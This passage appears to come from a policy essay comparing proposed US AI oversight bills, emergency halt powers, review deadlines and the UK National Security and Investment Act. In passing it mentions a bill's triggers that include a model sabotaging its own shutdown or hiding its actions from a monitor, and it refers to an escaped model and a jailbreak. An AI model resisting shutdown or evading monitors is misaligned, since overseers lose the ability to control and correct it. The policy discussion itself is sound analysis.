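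The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Ted Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar problem with pace. It would give companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. At Google's recent speed, a company could release a new model before it had to report an incident involving the previous one to the government.

### When slow review does little harm

A slow review is much less dangerous if the model stays off the market until the review ends. The public has to wait longer for a good model but is not exposed to a bad one in the meantime. A second set of reviewers may also notice something that a hurried official missed.

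Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, a hurried official lets through one dangerous model in five, and a joint review that takes 30 days longer lets through one in ten. Among 200 models, ten are dangerous, so the official lets two through and the joint review lets one through. The joint review stops one more dangerous model but delays 190 safe ones by 30 days each, a total of 5,700 days, or nearly 16 years.

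That trade is worthwhile if the dangerous model would have helped someone start an epidemic, but not if it would have written slightly better scam emails. The sum also leaves out the safe models that a hurried official would wrongly refuse, and counting them would favor the slower review. But it also treats every day of delay as equally harmful, when delay does more harm if the model would have helped engineers repair software that criminals were already attacking.

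The argument for patience holds only if an unreleased model is harmless, and the Hugging Face break-in shows that this is not always true. A release rule would not have prevented the break-in. The SAFE AI draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, also covers a model's use by the developer's own staff. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would also let Commerce restrict a company's development or internal use of a model. A slow review under either rule would delay the company's research as well as its sales, so companies would have more reason to fight it.

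### What should happen when time runs out?

A deadline with no consequence tends to move the delay elsewhere. Companies in CFIUS reviews withdraw and file again, and export licensing has slowed despite its 90-day limit. A deadline changes behaviour only if missing it triggers an outcome that the slowest agency would rather avoid.

The default should depend on which mistake officials could repair. If a developer plans to let anyone download a model, blocking release is the safer default, because nobody can take the copies back. For a small update to a model that stays on the developer's own computers, allowing release seems reasonable, since officials can still restrict it later.

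If a model can be released whenever the reviewing agency misses its deadline, an overloaded testing agency will let through models it never examined. If release has to wait for approval, an official can block a model without writing down a reason, and the developer has no decision to challenge. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a signed refusal once the deadline passes, although an understaffed agency might just sign a standard form.

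Deadlines also need to cover the work after a decision, the stage at which the Megaspeed listing reportedly stalled. A rule could let another member of the committee publish an agreed order if the lead department has not done so within, say, ten days. The Treasury's drafting of the November chip rule suggests this is possible, though a substitute may know less about the companies affected.

### Would voting help?

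Majority voting prevents one agency from holding up the rest, and it would help most with lifting a halt. If Congress copied the Entity List's rule that removals must be unanimous, a halt that most agencies no longer thought necessary could last for years.

Under majority rule, the other agencies may outvote the only one that understands the danger, as the earlier error rates showed. The NSA could easily be in that position on a model's hacking ability, and the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories on weapons design. A compromise would let the majority decide but give a specialist agency a few days to escalate a written objection. That delay seems acceptable for a release but far too long for a halt.

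A vote also adds little when the members all know what answer the President wants, as they did in the Nippon Steel case. A majority vote would add little on the Nuclear Weapons Council either, because Defense holds most of the seats.

### One official who can halt a model at once

In an emergency there is no time for a committee to decide, so the obvious answer is to let one official halt a model and have the other agencies review the order afterwards. This arrangement was also the better option in the earlier calculation on the June controls.

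The current proposals cover the first half of this arrangement more clearly than the second. The table compares two of the proposals with what happened in June.

| | Commerce's June letter | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | Commerce | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | Commerce |
| What must have happened | No standard published | A serious incident | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one |
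| When it ends | When Commerce lifts it | No expiry date | After 45 days if provisional, 90 if final |
| What silence means | Halt continues | Halt continues | Halt lapses |

Under Lieu's bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security, who issued the order, to reconsider it, and would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but a silent refusal would give the judges no new reasons to examine. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

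The July text of FRONTIER places more of the burden on the government. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it. The Commerce Secretary would have to lift the order once the company met those conditions, and could renew a final order only on a fresh finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the halt. These rules guard well against a halt that drags on because no official wants to sign off on ending it, but they also create a risk that a dangerous model will return because officials missed a deadline.

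Neither bill requires the other agencies to vote on a halt after it begins. A simple added rule would end the halt after seven days unless a majority of the reviewing agencies voted to continue it. The agencies could then disagree for a week without leaving a dangerous model running, and an agency that wanted a longer halt would have to persuade others.

The power to halt also needs a clear trigger. Lieu's bill covers incidents such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended behaviour. The jailbreak that reportedly worried officials in June would probably not qualify. It is less clear whether the Hugging Face break-in would, because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing in a "controlled environment", and lawyers could dispute whether an escaped model is still in one.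 The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have a looser standard in mind. Representative Sara Jacobs described a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which would let officials act before anyone was hurt but leave more to their judgement.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary on recent federal and Californian proposals, adds that officials and companies should know who has the authority to act and whether the shutdown procedure has been tested. A short exercise before June could have revealed that Anthropic had no way to cut off only its foreign users. Lieu's bill would also require companies to be able to suspend a single account, and would have Homeland Security consider milder steps such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or returning to an earlier version. An official who was unsure would then have options between doing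 nothing and cutting off every user.

If California's proposals meant that the state and the federal government could each order a shutdown, a company might need permission from both before it switched a model back on.

One person with this power could use it too freely. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, argues that presidents and their officials already have too much freedom to act in the name of an emergency. Expiry dates and a narrow trigger partly answer that objection, but they do not help if the official is too timid, or too friendly with the company, to order a halt.

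Congress could let either of two officials halt an AI model alone. If each missed 20 per cent of dangerous models, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss 4 per cent. But if each wrongly halted 10 per cent of safe models, together they would halt 19 per cent of them. That many false halts might be tolerable if each lasted a few days, but would be very damaging if they had no end date.

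### One minister decides

Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a single minister decides whether a takeover threatens national security. Other departments can advise but have no vote. The Investment Security Unit in the Cabinet Office examines the deals. If one looks risky, the minister can "call it in" for a full review and then issue a final order that sets conditions or prohibits the deal. Buyers must notify the government of purchases in certain sensitive sectors, including AI, and any such purchase completed without approval is void.

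The table combines figures from Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), Bristows' *NSIA report no 5* and Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026).

| Year to 31 March | Notifications | Notified deals reviewed | Share called in | Final orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,143 | 1,079 | 4.5% | 17 |
| 2026 | 1,324 | 1,220 | 4.4% | 9 |

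Only one of the nine orders in the latest year prohibited a deal. When one person decides, there can be no deadlock, and it is clear who was responsible for an order.

The British system is not especially quick, however, because a complicated deal takes time to investigate however many people vote on it. After a call-in, the minister has 30 working days and can take another 45, according to White & Case's *UK FDI*. The total is 15 weeks, or 105 calendar days, which is as long as CFIUS can take in exceptional cases, and the British limits apply only after an initial screening. Complex cases take 3.5 to 4 months from filing to decision, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published*, though it also gives a figure of about 110 working days, which would be closer to five months.

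Some of the delay comes before the review period starts. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that the unit took an average of 11 working days to accept a notification, and it can pause later deadlines by asking for information. Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSI Act annual report 2025-26* (2026) connects the growing caseload with existing complaints that the law covers too much and that reviews start late. The government plans to narrow the category of AI deals that buyers must notify, while widening the rules for other categories, including data centres. An AI regulator with strict deadlines could likewise treat applications as incomplete until it had time to read them.

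Dechert's lawyers think the fall in final orders may mean that the government has become more selective. It might also have become more eager for investment. In *It's that time of the year again* (2026), Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues say the annual report's foreword emphasises foreign investment and growth as well as security. A minister who wants both does not have to persuade a sceptical defence department before clearing a deal. The figures don't show whether eagerness for investment reduced the number of orders, because the deals may have been safer.

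Even when one person is responsible for a decision, they may leave office before they have to answer for it. The annual report came out on 14 July 2026, and White & Case's lawyers note that Louise Haigh took over as the deciding minister on 20 July. She must now answer questions about orders that someone else signed.

For AI, the British arrangement looks best suited to halts, where speed matters most, and to releases where the evidence is fairly clear. It looks worst for exports of weights, because a minister with trade interests could refuse an export for a hidden reason without having to convince any colleague who had seen the evidence.

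### A different owner for each failure

When agencies share a decision, the government can still name in advance who will answer for each kind of failure, so that investigators would know where to start. For a new model, the NSA's director might answer for a dangerous hacking ability that the tests missed, the Commerce Secretary for an order that came out late, and the head of CAISI for a months-long delay in clearing a safe model.

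The good record of Naval Reactors under a single director gives this idea some support. But Naval Reactors has a narrow job and a long history, so its success may have other causes.

An official who will take the blame for every dangerous release has a strong reason to refuse releases, so somebody should also have to answer for needless delay. Officials named as responsible can also become scapegoats, particularly if they lack the money or power to do the job. The NSA's director could hardly be blamed for missing a danger if the developer had refused to hand over the model, as the voluntary system allows.

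The private evaluators in MONITOR and FRONTIER would make it harder to assign responsibility, because they add another party that can make mistakes and take the blame. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent. A company that pays its own evaluator can also choose a lenient one unless the law prevents it.

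Developers can also be held responsible. SAFE AI would make them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In its comments on another blueprint for AI oversight, the institute argues that liability for severe harm gives the other duties consequences, but that the blueprint had not turned this principle into a workable standard. Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

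Investigators also have to learn that something went wrong. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version of FRONTIER, points out that incident reports would go to a single Under Secretary, which makes it clear who should have read them. The commentary also criticizes the bill for not protecting employees who report problems. Without their help, the Under Secretary may hear only what the company chooses to send.

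### Dissents on file and reasons in public

Recording disagreements takes little effort and makes later checks possible. Commerce's inspectors could count Defense's objections in their 1998 sample, but nobody outside CFIUS can say how its members first voted on the Nippon Steel sale. For AI models, each agency could record its view before seeing the others' and then explain any change.

There is little evidence that recorded dissents improve decisions. Officials who expect an investigation may object to everything to have a warning on file if something goes wrong. Others may have the real argument by phone to keep it off the record. Sealing the papers for a few years, except from inspectors and the relevant congressional committees, would reduce the temptation to write them with the press in mind.

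Published reasons help the companies and the public. Four days before Commerce's letter to Anthropic, *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticised Trump's new AI order for relying on broad discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking. The letter gave other developers a practical reason to share that concern, because they could not tell from it which abilities would get their own models restricted.

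Publishing all the evidence would be unwise if it explained how to get around a model's safeguards. Officials could still publish the type of danger, the standard they applied, whether they considered a milder restriction, and what the company must do to end the order. A vague notice would meet a weak version of this duty, as the order in the Harlan case did, so the law would have to list what each notice must contain.

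The UK government must publish notice of each final order, but the law does not require it to publish anything about individual deals before that stage, according to its *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). In the latest year, the government issued nine final orders, while well over a thousand deals went ahead without one. A similar rule for AI would require officials to explain why they stopped a model but not why they approved one. Approvals of the most capable models therefore need published reasons at least as much as refusals do, even if the notice leaves out the test results.
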